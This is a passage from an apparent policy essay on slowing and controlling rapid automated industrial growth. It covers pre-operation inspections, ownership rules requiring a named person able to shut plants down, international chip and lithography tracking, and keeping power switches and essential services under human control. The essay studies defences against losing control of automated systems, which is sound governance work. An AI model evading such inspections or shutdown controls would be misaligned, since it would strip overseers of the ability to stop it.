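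A final inspection before a plant could switch on would slow growth more, because the finished machines would stand idle until the plant passed. By Binder's formula, lengthening the average lag for all capital from six months to two years would raise the doubling time from about 14 months to 22. Governments could enforce the inspection by controlling the power connection, as Texas did, but they would also have to cover plants that generate their own electricity. Countries that skipped the inspection would grow faster, so the rule would need trade penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol.

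Ownership rules could keep someone responsible for each plant by requiring a named person with the legal power and technical means to shut it down. They could also ban 15-year supply contracts that cannot be ended early, and limit how much of a country's energy any one owner controls. Companies can avoid rules by registering abroad, so governments should attach these duties to the site, which cannot move. Governments would also need a public register of the real owners, and courts and police that did not depend on those owners' machines.

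International inspectors would have to check all these limits. Clearer Thinking discusses inspections, chip tracking and an agreement between the United States and China as possible ways to buy time. Lithography machines are a good place to start because ASML makes so few of them, and inspectors could then follow the chips to data centres. Robots would be harder to count because a robot factory can look much like a car factory. Inspections would also have to be frequent, because if industry doubled every year, it could grow by about 19% between quarterly visits.

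Inspectors can only report a violation, so someone else must be able to act on it. Countries in the agreement could stop selling parts to the offender, but that would work only while the offender still needed them. Cutting the power would work for longer if people on site controlled the switches. They would also need farms, water pumps and hospitals that could keep running without the automated system.
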